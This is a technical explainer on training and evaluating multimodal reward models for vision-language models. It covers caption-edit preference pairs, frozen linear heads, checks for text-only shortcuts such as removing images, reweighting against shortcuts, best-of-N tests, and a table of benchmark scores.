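Changing a word by rule takes almost no resources and keeps the author, style and length of a response the same. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026), the source of the pair with the red and blue fences, tests how much a reward model can learn from such edits. It then replaces the edits with the policy's own mistakes.

### Five ways to spoil a caption

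Li, Fan and colleagues took the chosen responses from PixMo, a public set of image descriptions. They call these responses web captions, but the text began as speech. In *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024) asked people to describe each image aloud for 60 to 90 seconds.

A short program alters each caption to make the rejected response. The table shows the mix of alterations in a set of 15,000 pairs, with the horse photograph as the example.

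| Edit | Example | Share of pairs | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one colour, number, size or spatial word | "Red fence" becomes "blue fence" | 50% | 1.00 |
| Change every such word | "Three white horses behind a blue fence" | 15% | 1.00 |
| Replace the ending | The last sentences describe another photograph | 17% | 0.82 |
| Shuffle | Sentences change order and about 30% disappear | 10% | 0.69 |
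| Use another image's caption | A description of a ring | 8% | 1.10 |

The program builds 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. As with any pair made by damaging a copy of a caption, the label is reliable only if the original caption is correct. A shuffled caption can still be true, in which case it is worse only because it is incomplete and badly ordered.

### A score from a middle layer

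Inside a VLM, each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that every layer revises. Li, Fan and colleagues froze Qwen3-VL, an open VLM, and read the hidden states at one layer. The score is

s = w · (1/n) Σ hₜ,

where hₜ is the hidden state of token t in the response, n is the number of tokens and w is a list of weights, known as a linear head. The formula averages the hidden states, multiplies each number in the average by its weight and adds up the results. For the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL the head has 2,048 weights, and training changes nothing else. It takes about a thousandth of the computation of full fine-tuning, not counting the pass through the frozen model that both need.

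(Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, also train a small head on a text model's hidden states. They create extra pairs by adding noise to a compressed version of those states, but they need labelled pairs to start from and used 1,000.)

The best layer was four layers below the top for the 2B model, six for the 4B, and twelve for the 8B and 32B. A likely reason is that the last layers specialise in predicting the next word. The researchers chose the layer by its accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench. For the 4B model, the chosen layer scored 68.0% on VL-RewardBench and the last layer 65.9%. On hallucination, the scores were 77.4% and 70.0%. A developer with no labels for choosing a layer could lose about that much accuracy by defaulting to the last one.

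Training takes eight pairs at a time and compares every chosen caption with every rejected one:

L = (1/64) Σᵢ Σⱼ −log σ(0.1 (sᵢ⁺ − sⱼ⁻)),

where sᵢ⁺ is the score of the i-th chosen caption and sⱼ⁻ the score of the j-th rejected one. This is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over 64 comparisons, and the factor of 0.1 means that a lead of 22 points counts as 90% confidence. The red-fence caption competes once with its blue-fence copy and seven times with altered captions of other photographs. Only 8 of the 64 comparisons therefore isolate an edit.

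The loss comes from earlier work on text by an overlapping team. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan et al., 2026) treated the real continuation of a web passage as the chosen response and continuations of other passages as the rejected ones. The resulting reward models improved mathematics answers at least as much as supervised ones of similar size.

### Why the head learns whatever separates the two sides

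Nothing in the loss mentions accuracy. Each comparison pushes the weights towards the difference between the two averaged hidden states, d = h⁺ − h⁻, and the push is stronger when the head still prefers the wrong caption. With a simple penalty λ on large weights, training settles where

w = (0.1/λ) × average of [σ(−0.1 w · d) d].

The term σ(−0.1 w · d) is the probability that the head gives to the wrong order. The weights are therefore an average of the differences in the training pairs, in which the hardest pairs count most. (The researchers' optimiser, AdamW, handles the penalty differently, so the equation is only a guide to the heads they trained.)

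Suppose one number in the hidden state tracks whether the colours in a caption match the image, and another tracks whether a person or a model wrote the text. Editing the colours changes only the first number. But if people wrote all the chosen captions and a model wrote all the rejected ones, the second number differs in every pair. If colour accuracy differs by the same amount in only one pair in ten, authorship gets at least ten times the weight of colour accuracy.

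Li, Fan and colleagues trained a head on such a set, with PixMo captions as chosen and the policy's captions of the same images as rejected. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, far below chance. Preferring text that sounds human doesn't help when models wrote both responses, and on this benchmark it evidently favours the worse one. When the head chose among 16 captions from the policy, 42.3% of its choices mentioned an absent object, averaged over four tests, compared with 39.1% of captions picked at random.

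In another control, the researchers applied the edits to the policy's own captions. The head scored 68.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, about the same as with human captions. This suggests that the chosen captions don't have to come from people, provided the rejected ones are edited copies of them. The pairs in this version contain no human-written captions, so apart from the choice of layer, it comes close to the strongest sense of "without human annotation".

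Using captions of other images as the rejected responses failed for a different reason. A model trained only on these pairs reached 99% accuracy on them but 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, while the untrained model got 56.3% by preferring the response it found more probable. The model can reject a caption about a ring just by noticing that the photograph shows horses, which doesn't help it choose between captions that describe a red fence and a blue one. This run fine-tuned the language model instead of a frozen head. A matching run on same-image edits reached 58.2%, so the difference is real but modest.

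Length is harder to control for than authorship. Word swaps hold it fixed within a pair, but most of the 64 comparisons involve captions of different images, whose lengths vary. The 2B head came to prefer shorter responses and scored 99.8% on safety in Multimodal RewardBench, while the 8B head came to prefer longer ones and scored 18.7%. These scores don't measure safety, so the researchers compare heads on five categories that leave out safety and short visual questions.

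Other training choices had little effect on benchmark accuracy. Choosing the best of 540 combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and the factor in the loss changed it by 0.03 points. Using four times as many pairs, or ordering them from easy to hard, changed it by at most 1.4 points.

### Edited captions against RLAIF-V pairs

RLAIF-V's pairs, which a VLM labelled claim by claim, are a strong baseline. The table shows the 2B model's percentage accuracy with 15,000 pairs of each kind. The last column leaves out the 326 benchmark pairs that overlap with RLAIF-V's data.

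| Training pairs | What training changed | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word edits | Head | 57.4 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| All five kinds of edit | Head | 58.4 | 67.9 | Not reported |
| RLAIF-V | Head | 54.4 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | All but the vision encoder | 61.3 | 73.5 | 72.7 |

When the language model is frozen, edited captions score three to four points higher on the first benchmark and two to five points higher on the second. They also give the model more text to learn from, because they are 2.4 times as long as RLAIF-V's responses. The advantage disappears on the first benchmark when the language model is trained too, and on the second the two are about level when the overlap is removed.

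A frozen head seems unable to make much use of RLAIF-V, since it ordered only 55.1% of held-out pairs correctly. Two responses sampled from one model can differ in many ways, and those differences probably aren't consistent enough across pairs for a single set of weights to separate the responses. This result is therefore not a reason for a developer who can fine-tune a model to discard model-labelled pairs.

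One-word edits also beat the full mixture on VL-RewardBench, and changing three words or all of them made little difference to the overall score. Because one-word edits keep length fixed, they look like the better starting point for anyone copying the method.

### How the 32B head compares with GPT-4o

The head on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL beats GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench overall. The categories show where the lead comes from.

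| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Macro | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B head | 47.5 | 81.0 | 66.3 | 64.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 62.4 | 65.8 |

The head leads only on hallucination, which makes up 60% of the benchmark. On the macro average, which Li, Wei and colleagues recommend, its lead shrinks to 2.5 points. Some of the hallucination pairs also come from POVID, where GPT-4V added errors similar to the edits the head trained on, although the images don't overlap.

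The comparison with GPT-4o is also out of date, because the table uses the August 2024 version and GPT-5.4 has since scored 78.3%. The 32B head trained on mixed edits doesn't lead the scalar reward models on every measure either. Its macro average is lower than that of *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*, which has 7 billion parameters and averages 70.0%, and lower than the 66.5% of the 2B head trained on one-word edits.

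The head and GPT-4o score about the same on the other two benchmarks. On the public part of Multimodal RewardBench, which the researchers also used to choose the layer, the head scores 73.3% and GPT-4o 72.8%. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the head averages 59.9% and GPT-4o 59.7%. The 32B Qwen3-VL itself scored 64.6% there when used as a judge, so the frozen model can judge better by writing out a verdict than the head can by reading its hidden states. The head's advantage is that it takes less compute.

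### Two heads with the same score

Two heads can score the same on a benchmark and still have learned different things. Li, Fan and colleagues ranked the edits by how much each one lowered CLIP's score for the match between caption and image. They trained one 2B head on the quarter of edits with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest.

The heads nearly tied on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 60.3% and 59.7%. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, the head trained on the edits that CLIP noticed scored 78.4% and the other 72.0%, but on reasoning the first scored 56.8% and the other 63.4%. A developer who looked only at Multimodal RewardBench would have no reason to choose between the two heads.

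The reason the heads differed is less clear. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and these captions average 150 words. In 43% of the pairs, the edit falls after that cutoff, and the small-drop quarter comes from those pairs. One head therefore learned mostly from edits near the beginning of captions and the other from edits near the end. Repeating the split with short captions would show whether the heads differed because of where the edits were or because CLIP couldn't process some of them.

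### Choosing among a policy's own answers

A reward model that picks well from a benchmark's pairs may still pick badly from answers written by the policy it has to improve. The researchers had 2B and 8B policies write 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts and used the heads to choose among them. The prompts covered image descriptions, two exam-style benchmarks (MathVista and MMMU) and hard questions Claude had written about photographs.

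On descriptions, the edit-trained heads did not improve on the policy's default caption. On MathVista and MMMU, majority voting beat the head by 1.4 to 3.8 points. The heads helped only with the hard questions, where the 8B policy often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. Majority voting was right on 66.8% of these, the 8B head on 74.0% and the 2B head on 77.6%. The 2B head did better than the 8B head despite scoring lower on VL-RewardBench. But choosing the answer to which an untrained 2B model assigned the highest probability was right on 76.0%, so the training added little if anything.

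Li, Wei and colleagues found a close correlation between VL-RewardBench accuracy and best-of-eight results, but they compared judges of very different strength on a single exam benchmark. The heads here are much closer in ability and the tasks vary, so there is less reason to expect benchmark rank to predict usefulness.

Another test suggests why the heads fail on descriptions. The researchers added copies of captions, each with one planted error, to the 16 candidates. Every scorer they tried ranked the original above its damaged copy at least 93% of the time, but the gap in score was small compared with the spread among the 16. A head can detect that "blue" made a particular caption worse, but not whether a caption with a blue fence is worse than a differently worded one with an invented dog.

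### Training on checked answers

The second procedure trains the head on the policy's own answers, since those are what it has to rank. A checker that needs little compute marks each of the 16 answers to a prompt as right or wrong, and the head trains on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same prompt. For exam questions, the checker compares the answer with the known one. For descriptions, it uses CHAIR and marks a caption wrong if it mentions an object that isn't in the image. The head and the loss stay the same.

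This produced 3,462 pairs, 70% of them from MathVista and MMMU. The table shows the share of chosen captions that mention an absent object. COCO and COCO-2 are two sets of 500 prompts, and the last column assumes a perfect choice among the 16.

| Prompts and policy | Default caption (%) | Edit-trained 8B head (%) | Head trained on checked answers (%) | Perfect choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 2B | 34.6 | 37.6 | 31.2 | 6.6 |
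| COCO, 8B | 37.4 | 40.0 | 33.2 | 9.0 |
| COCO-2, 2B | 36.2 | 39.6 | 29.4 | 5.6 |
| COCO-2, 8B | 40.2 | 41.4 | 34.4 | 9.4 |

The new head lowers the rate by an average of 5.1 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1), about a sixth of the reduction a perfect choice would achieve.

The training pairs came from the same pools of answers that the researchers tested on. A head trained without any COCO-2 pairs still lowered the rate on COCO-2 by 4.1 points (1.1 to 6.9), compared with 6.3 for the head trained on those prompts. The smaller figure is a better guide to performance on new images. The paper calls COCO-2 a task that this head never trained on, but the head had trained on captions for the other set of COCO prompts.

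CHAIR supplied both the labels and the measurement, so the result shows only that the chosen captions mention fewer absent objects. CHAIR recognises only 80 types of object, as *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* explains. The head may also have learned to prefer less detailed captions, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test whether the captions stayed informative. The checker takes little work to use only because people had already labelled and described the COCO images. A person or program would first have to list the objects in a developer's own photographs.

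An object detector can do that job, and the researchers used OWLv2 in a version of the procedure with generated images. On 160 difficult prompts, a head trained on 3,000 checked pairs raised the share of images that passed the detector's test by 5.4 percentage points over random choice. Using CLIP without such training raised it by 3.0 points. The interval for the head's gain runs from 0.5 to 10.3 points, so its lead over CLIP is uncertain. The detector was also again used both to label the pairs and to measure the result.

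The 2B head got better at choosing captions, but its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, down from 67.9% for the edit-trained head it replaced. It was trained mostly on pairs of right and wrong exam answers, and its hallucination score fell from 76.9% to 68.8%. According to the paper's abstract, the new head scores lower on every reward benchmark, but its score on the reasoning task of Multimodal RewardBench 2 rose slightly, from 53.3% to 53.9%.

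The loss may also be avoidable. At 4B, a head trained first on edits and then on 2,400 checked pairs scored 69.0% on VL-RewardBench, one point above a head trained on edits alone. A head trained only on the checked pairs scored 61.6%. There are no reported results for how well the 4B heads choose captions, so it remains open whether one head can do well on both captions and VL-RewardBench.

### Checked and random pairs in DPO

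The checked pairs can also train the policy directly. Li, Fan and colleagues ran DPO on the 2B policy with three sets of pairs made from its own answers: the checked pairs, pairs of the answers that the edit-trained 8B head scored highest and lowest, and pairs drawn and ordered at random. The table gives the results on 500 descriptions.

| Training pairs | Captions with an absent object (%) | Absent objects among all objects named (%) | Average words |
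|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 8.3 | 245 |
| Checked | 41.4 | 7.3 | 242 |
| Chosen by the head | 39.0 | 7.9 | 228 |
| Random | 41.2 | 8.2 | 245 |

Random pairs lowered the first measure as much as checked pairs did. A random order carries no information about which answer is better, so the improvement can't come from the labels. The improvement is 17 captions out of 500 and may be partly chance. The head's pairs did best on this measure, but they also shortened the captions by 7%, which may have helped.

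The checker looks better on the second measure, which random pairs hardly changed and checked pairs lowered by a full point. However, there were 3,462 checked pairs and only 1,999 random ones, so the checked set also gave the policy more training. None of the three sets changed accuracy on MathVista or MMMU by more than 1.8 points.

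## Checking what the reward model has learned

A reward model can order its training pairs correctly without checking the responses against the image. If the rejected responses in a dataset tend to be longer, or to mention details that nobody asked about, the model can learn to penalise those features and still do well on held-out pairs from the same source. A pattern in the text that predicts the label without the image is a text-only shortcut. Developers can look for shortcuts before they use the reward model in training, starting with the check that takes the least effort.

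### Remove the image

The developer runs the finished reward model on its usual test pairs with and without the images and compares the accuracies. Li, Wen and colleagues did this in an ICML 2025 paper. They trained scalar reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open VLM, on three datasets: VLFeedback, which GPT-4V scored; POVID, where GPT-4V added errors to correct answers; and RLHF-V, where people corrected a model's mistakes. They also trained versions that never received an image. The table gives accuracy in per cent on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

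| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With images | With images | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| With images | Without | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| Without | With images | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Without | Without | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

Removing the images at test time lowered the trained reward models' scores by 2.8 points on average, so these models hardly relied on the images. Models trained and tested without images scored within 1.2 points of those that had images throughout, so most of the labels can be predicted from the wording of the pairs alone.

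A reward model can sometimes score well without images for a legitimate reason. GPT-4V also rated VLFeedback's responses for helpfulness, which can be judged partly from the text. But POVID's rejected responses are worse because they contain errors about the picture, and a model without access to the picture still identifies 99.5% of them. Accuracy that barely changes without images is a sign of failure when the pairs should be impossible to judge from the text alone. By contrast, the merged model described earlier lost about 15 points on VL-RewardBench when its images were removed.

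A variation is to replace the image with an unrelated photograph, which should lower the score of an accurate caption. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* reports that its model tends to give low scores when the image and text don't match. This suggests that the model uses the image, although the paper illustrates the point with selected examples.

### Test on pairs made another way

A shortcut usually works only on pairs made the same way as the training pairs, so the next check is to test the model on a dataset built by a different method. Li, Wen and colleagues tested each of their models on all three datasets.

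| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy was 91.4% on the dataset a model had trained on and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID did no better than guessing on RLHF-V, although both datasets are about errors in describing images.

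The variety of VLFeedback's responses is a more likely reason for its better results than its size. Twelve models wrote the responses, so no single habit of wording marks the worse ones. Size made little difference, since with 3,000 instructions instead of 79,000, the model's average on the other two datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%. Each instruction has four responses, though, so 3,000 of them can still yield up to 18,000 pairs, about as many as POVID has.

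A drop in performance from one dataset to another doesn't prove that a model learned a shortcut, because the datasets may also disagree about what makes a response better. VLFeedback rewards helpfulness, while RLHF-V mostly rewards accuracy. Li, Wen and colleagues assume that all three datasets share the goal of faithful and helpful responses, which is only roughly true. The drop is stronger evidence of a shortcut when the model also does well without images, as it did here.

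### How POVID's errors give themselves away

When GPT-4V adds an error to a correct answer, it often adds description that the question didn't ask for. For example, if the question is "What colour is the fence?" and the correct answer is "The fence is red," the rejected version might be "The fence is blue, and a dog is sleeping beside it." A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs can learn to score answers with irrelevant detail lower, without using the image to check the colour.

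The model would then fail if the extra detail moved to the other answer. It might prefer "The fence is blue" to "The fence is red, and two horses are standing beside it." Li, Wen and colleagues built an example of this kind by slightly changing two responses. Neither the model with images nor the text-only version scored the correct response higher.

They also measured how much this matters across a whole test set, using a quantity they call Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD). They start with two copies of the same VLM and train one on a dataset with its images and the other on the same dataset without them. The text-only copy then judges pairs from a different dataset, which divides them into those it gets right and those it gets wrong. SFD is a difference between two accuracies of the model with images:

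SFD = accuracy where the text-only copy is right − accuracy where it is wrong.

Suppose the text-only copy gets 60 pairs right in an invented test set of 100. If the model with images is right on 54 of those 60 and on 18 of the other 40, its accuracies are 90% and 45%, and SFD is 45 points. Its overall accuracy is 72%, even though it does slightly worse than guessing on the pairs where the wording misleads the text-only copy.

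When the training and test datasets differed, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations and averaged 39.5. Some gap would probably remain even for a model that used images well, because both copies will fail on a mislabelled pair. SFD is therefore most useful for comparing two reward models on the same division of pairs.

### Giving more weight to pairs the wording can't settle

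Finding shortcuts in a dataset doesn't make it useless. Li, Wen and colleagues train the two copies side by side and multiply the main model's loss on each pair by

weight = L(text) / [L(image) + L(text)],

where L(text) is the text-only copy's Bradley-Terry loss on the pair and L(image) is the main model's. Training treats the weight as a fixed number, so the main model can't lower its loss by manipulating the weight.

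Suppose the main model gives the labelled winner a probability of 0.6 on two pairs, so its loss is 0.51 on each. On the first pair, the text-only copy gives the winner 0.9, so the copy's loss is 0.11 and the pair's weight is 0.17. On the second, the copy gives the winner 0.3, which raises its loss to 1.20 and the weight to 0.70. The second pair therefore counts about four times as much as the first.

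Li, Wen and colleagues also relate the weight to the information in the image. Averaged over many pairs, the weight is approximately 1/(2 − ρ), where the image removes a share ρ of the uncertainty left by the text. This average rises from 0.5 when the image adds nothing to 1 when it removes all of that uncertainty.

With this change, average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on a model's own dataset fell only from 91.4% to 90.2%. SFD fell in all six combinations. Models with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained less, 6.4 and 6.8 points. The developer has to train a second model but can delete it after training, so scoring takes no more compute than before.

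The remedy works best when the labels are reliable, because a text-only copy can also disagree with a label when the label is wrong. If both copies give the labelled winner a probability of 0.1, the weight is 0.5, about three times that of the easy pair above. On a dataset with many labelling mistakes, the method could therefore give those mistakes more influence on training.

Using a larger model or giving it more image detail helps less. Models of every size did poorly when trained on POVID and tested on RLHF-V. Dividing each image into more pieces to show finer details somewhat improved accuracy for the POVID and RLHF-V models, but going from six pieces to twelve barely lowered SFD.

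### Whether small edits leave fewer marks

POVID's results support ByteDance Seed's doubt that reward models trained on edited responses generalise. Such a model may learn to recognise editing instead of errors. Li, Fan and colleagues reply that their edits change one word and keep the author, style and length the same, which leaves far fewer signs of editing for a model to recognise.

The training results partly support this. A frozen 2B head ordered 82% of held-out pairs correctly when one word had changed, compared with 97.3% for three words and 99.6% when every colour, number, size and spatial word had changed. One-word edits are harder to spot than POVID's additions, which the fine-tuned model identified every time. Part of this difference may come from the frozen head, which has only 2,048 weights and can't learn as many quirks of wording as a fine-tuned model.

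Swapping a word can still leave clues in the text that the caption is wrong. Changing "red" to "purple" makes the fence unusual, and a text-only model could learn that unusual colours tend to be wrong. If a long caption mentions the fence's colour twice and the program changes only one mention, the caption also contradicts itself.

The one-word head generalises to pairs made in other ways. It scores 70.9% overall on VL-RewardBench, while the same VLM before training scores 56.9% when it picks the response to which it assigns the higher probability. However, some of the benchmark's hallucination pairs come from POVID, so recognising edits may help on those pairs. The gain on Multimodal RewardBench, from 56.3% to 67.3% overall, is also hard to interpret because that score includes the safety pairs, which reward a preference for shorter responses.

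Small edits of equal length therefore look safer than added descriptions, but a developer should still check by retraining the reward head without the images. If its accuracy stays near 50% on one-word edits, the wording alone is little help in predicting which caption is preferred. The published ablations for the caption-edit heads don't include this test.

### Swap the order, balance length and include ties

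A judge that reads both responses together needs the order test described earlier. Suppose a judge is right in both orders on 50% of pairs, wrong in both on 10%, and changes its verdict with the order on the other 40%. Its average accuracy is 70%, but it reliably prefers the better response on only 50% of pairs. A judge fails the test when the gap between these two figures is large.

Length affects scalar models as well. In the datasets that Li, Wen and colleagues used, the chosen response was the longer one in 31.5% of POVID pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs. A model that always picked the longer response would be right about two thirds of the time on RLHF-V. To test whether a model relies on length, the developer can compare its accuracy on pairs where the better response is longer with its accuracy on pairs where it is shorter.

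Equal accuracy on both kinds of pair doesn't rule out other shortcuts. When Li, Wen and colleagues balanced the lengths in their test sets, their text-only models became only slightly less accurate, so the models had evidently learned finer patterns as well as length.

Calculating the correlation between score and length also helps, because a model's preference for longer or shorter text can be hard to predict from its training data. For the caption-edit heads, the correlation was −0.57 at 2B and +0.44 at 8B, although both were trained on the same kinds of edit.

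*InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* removes training pairs whose chosen response is much longer than the rejected one. This should stop the model from equating length with quality, but a one-sided filter could also teach it to prefer short answers. When the team dropped the filter, the policy trained with the reward model scored higher on open-ended benchmarks. The paper attributes this to graders such as GPT-4o, which tend to overrate long responses. A developer whose reward model and benchmark both favour length could mistake longer answers for better ones.

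Ties test whether a model invents differences. Standard Bradley-Terry training doesn't include them, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-VL Reward*, deliberately excluded pairs of equal or nearly equal quality from the training data of their scalar model. Chen, Huang and colleagues allow for ties in VL-MDR's loss. For a score difference δ, the loss is

- max(0, 0.3 − δ) if the first response is better
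- δ² if the two are equally good.

If two captions describe the horses' position equally well but get location scores 0.5 apart, the loss is 0.25, and training pulls the scores together. However, the researchers kept only pairs with a clear overall winner, so VL-MDR is trained on ties in single dimensions but not on ties between whole responses.

A simple test is to score two correct answers that differ only in wording and compare the gap with the drop caused by a real error. Wang, Wang and colleagues give an example of two long solutions to a geometry problem that both reach the right answer, π/4. Skywork-VL Reward scores one at 5.86 and the other at −15.5. They attribute the lower score to repeated use of the word "wait", but the first solution also uses it several times. Preferring the first is reasonable because the second rambles more, but a gap of 21 points implies near certainty. If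 a wrong answer in clear prose lost fewer points than that, the reward model would favour style over correctness.

### Rank answers from the policy to be trained

The last check tests the reward model on answers from the policy it will be used to improve, since accuracy on benchmark pairs may not predict how well it ranks those answers. Li, Wen and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question from InternVL2-8B and used each reward model to select one. GPT-4o graded the selected answers on three benchmarks, including the hallucination test MMHal-V. Higher scores are better on all three.

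| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

The clearest sign that a reward model has failed is that it selects a worse answer than one picked without it. This happened with the POVID model on LLaVA-Bench, despite its perfect score on its own test pairs, and with the RLHF-V model on MM-Vet. The reweighted models did better in all nine comparisons. Some differences are small, and LLaVA-Bench has only 60 questions, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be chance. It is also the best evidence that reweighting helps in practice, because it doesn't depend on how the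 test pairs were built.

A second sign is quality that rises at first and then falls as the reward model chooses from more answers. The developer doesn't need new samples to test this. If M answers are in order of reward, the answer in place k is the best-scoring one in a random group of N with probability

C(M − k, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting each answer's quality by this probability gives the expected quality of best-of-N selection.

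Suppose a reward model scores four answers whose true quality, from the highest reward to the lowest, is 2, 5, 4 and 1. Picking one at random gives an average quality of 3.0. Choosing the highest-reward answer from a random two raises the average to 3.3, but choosing from three lowers it to 2.75, and choosing from all four gives 2.0. The reward model correctly ranks the worst answer last but overrates the top one, and reinforcement learning would push the policy towards similar answers. Li, Wen and colleagues report that their reweighted models held up better than the standard ones as the number of answers grew.

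The developer should also compare the reward model with selectors that need no extra training, such as majority voting or a VLM that hasn't been trained as a reward model. Wang, Wang and colleagues used Skywork-VL Reward to build preference pairs for a reasoning model, and the reasoning model's MathVista score rose from 69.2% to 73.5%. Pairs built with InternVL3-8B, which had no reward-model training, raised the score to 71.8%, so most of the gain didn't require a specially trained reward model.

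### How two widely used reward models got their labels

Skywork-VL Reward and IXC-2.5-Reward (the model in *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward*) often serve as baselines for newer methods. Both are scalar models with 7 billion parameters, trained partly on RLAIF-V.

Wang, Wang and colleagues built the training data for Skywork-VL Reward from RLAIF-V, LLaVA-Critic's data and the Skywork text collection. They describe the text pairs as human-preferred, although most of that collection is synthetic. They removed duplicates and pairs with doubtful labels, then trained a preliminary reward model on the remaining 200,000 pairs. When that model gave the chosen response a low score, or scored the two responses almost equally, GPT-4o wrote a new chosen response. The final set of about 190,000 pairs also includes around 50,000 human comparisons of answers to science and mathematics problems.

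Having GPT-4o rewrite the chosen responses makes close pairs clearer. But if GPT-4o wrote many of the chosen responses and few of the rejected ones, the reward model could learn to recognise GPT-4o's style as a shortcut. One of the caption heads described earlier failed this way and scored below chance. Skywork-VL Reward scores much higher, so it can't rely on style alone, but removing the images would help show how much style contributes.

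IXC-2.5-Reward has a similar weakness. Besides using public preference data on text and images, its developers built pairs from reference answers in existing training sets, which served as the chosen responses, and rejected responses generated by their own VLM. For general questions and documents, they used GPT-4o to confirm that the rejected response was worse. For mathematics, they used a program to compare answers with known solutions. The labels may well be accurate, but the chosen and rejected responses still come from different sources.

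### Trained reward models on VL-RewardBench

The table lists trained reward models by date, with the caption-edit heads of October 2026 last. Values marked "calc." come from published category scores.

| Model | Base model | Preference data | Overall (%) | Macro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward | InternLM-XComposer2.5, 7B | Public preferences; new pairs checked by GPT-4o or against known answers | 65.8 | 70.0 |
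| CAREVL | Qwen2-VL, 7B | 75,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o and checked by text reward models | 67.8 | 65.6 (calc.) |
| Skywork-VL Reward | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 190,000 pairs labelled by models and people | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| Self-improving judge | Llama-3.2-Vision, 11B | Its own altered descriptions and majority answers | 53.3 (calc.) | 53.8 |
| MSRL | InternVL3.5, 8B | 440,000 text pairs and about 20,000 multimodal pairs | 76.8 (calc.) | 75.9 |
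| VL-MDR | Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 321,000 public pairs with labels confirmed by three VLMs | 73.1 | 71.8 |
| Caption-edit head | Qwen3-VL, 32B | 15,000 pairs with mixed edits | 72.4 | 64.9 |
| Caption-edit head | Qwen3-VL, 2B | 15,000 pairs with one-word edits | 70.9 | 66.5 |

This ranking doesn't cover the whole field. The 4-billion-parameter model from Yang, Ma and colleagues has a macro average of 82.2%, higher than any of these. The order also depends on the measure. IXC-2.5-Reward is 6.6 points behind the 32B caption-edit head overall but 5.1 points ahead on the macro average.

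Changing only the base model can produce score gaps as large as many of these. Trained on the same 15,000 mixed edits, a head on the 4B Qwen3-VL scores 68.0% overall and one on the 32B version scores 72.4%. A head on GLM-4.1V-9B, from another model family, scores only 60.2%, even though GLM did better than the 4B Qwen model before training. The 32B head's lead over CAREVL is therefore weak evidence on whether edited captions are better training data than GPT-4o's labels.

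MSRL also benefits from a recent base model. Wang, Huo and colleagues trained a comparison judge from the same base model on multimodal pairs alone, and its macro average is already higher than CAREVL's. Only MSRL's further gain of 9.3 points can therefore reflect its text data and training method. The 4B version of the comparison judge scored about six points lower because of model size alone.

Comparisons between models with the same base are more informative about data. CAREVL and the self-improving judge both have versions built on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, so the lead described earlier for CAREVL's version must come from its labels and training methods. Skywork-VL Reward and VL-MDR also share a base model and have the same overall accuracy, but Skywork-VL Reward does better on hallucination (80.0% against 75.2%) and VL-MDR does better on reasoning (69.1% against 61.0%). Because both the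 data and the scoring method differ, the table doesn't show how much each contributes to these differences.

Improvement over the untrained base model is a poor substitute for such comparisons, because published scores for the same base model differ. Wang, Wang and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 48.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Chen, Huang and colleagues report 31.9%. Both trained models reach 73.1%, which could be a gain of about 25 or 41 points depending on the baseline used.

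Overlap between training data and the benchmark also raises some scores. IXC-2.5-Reward, Skywork-VL Reward and VL-MDR all trained on data from RLAIF-V, which overlaps with 326 of the benchmark's pairs. Li, Fan and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V got 80% of those pairs right, while models that hadn't trained on it got 60% to 64%. An advantage of that size would add four to five points to a model's overall accuracy, enough for the 2B caption-edit head to match Skywork-VL Reward and VL-MDR.
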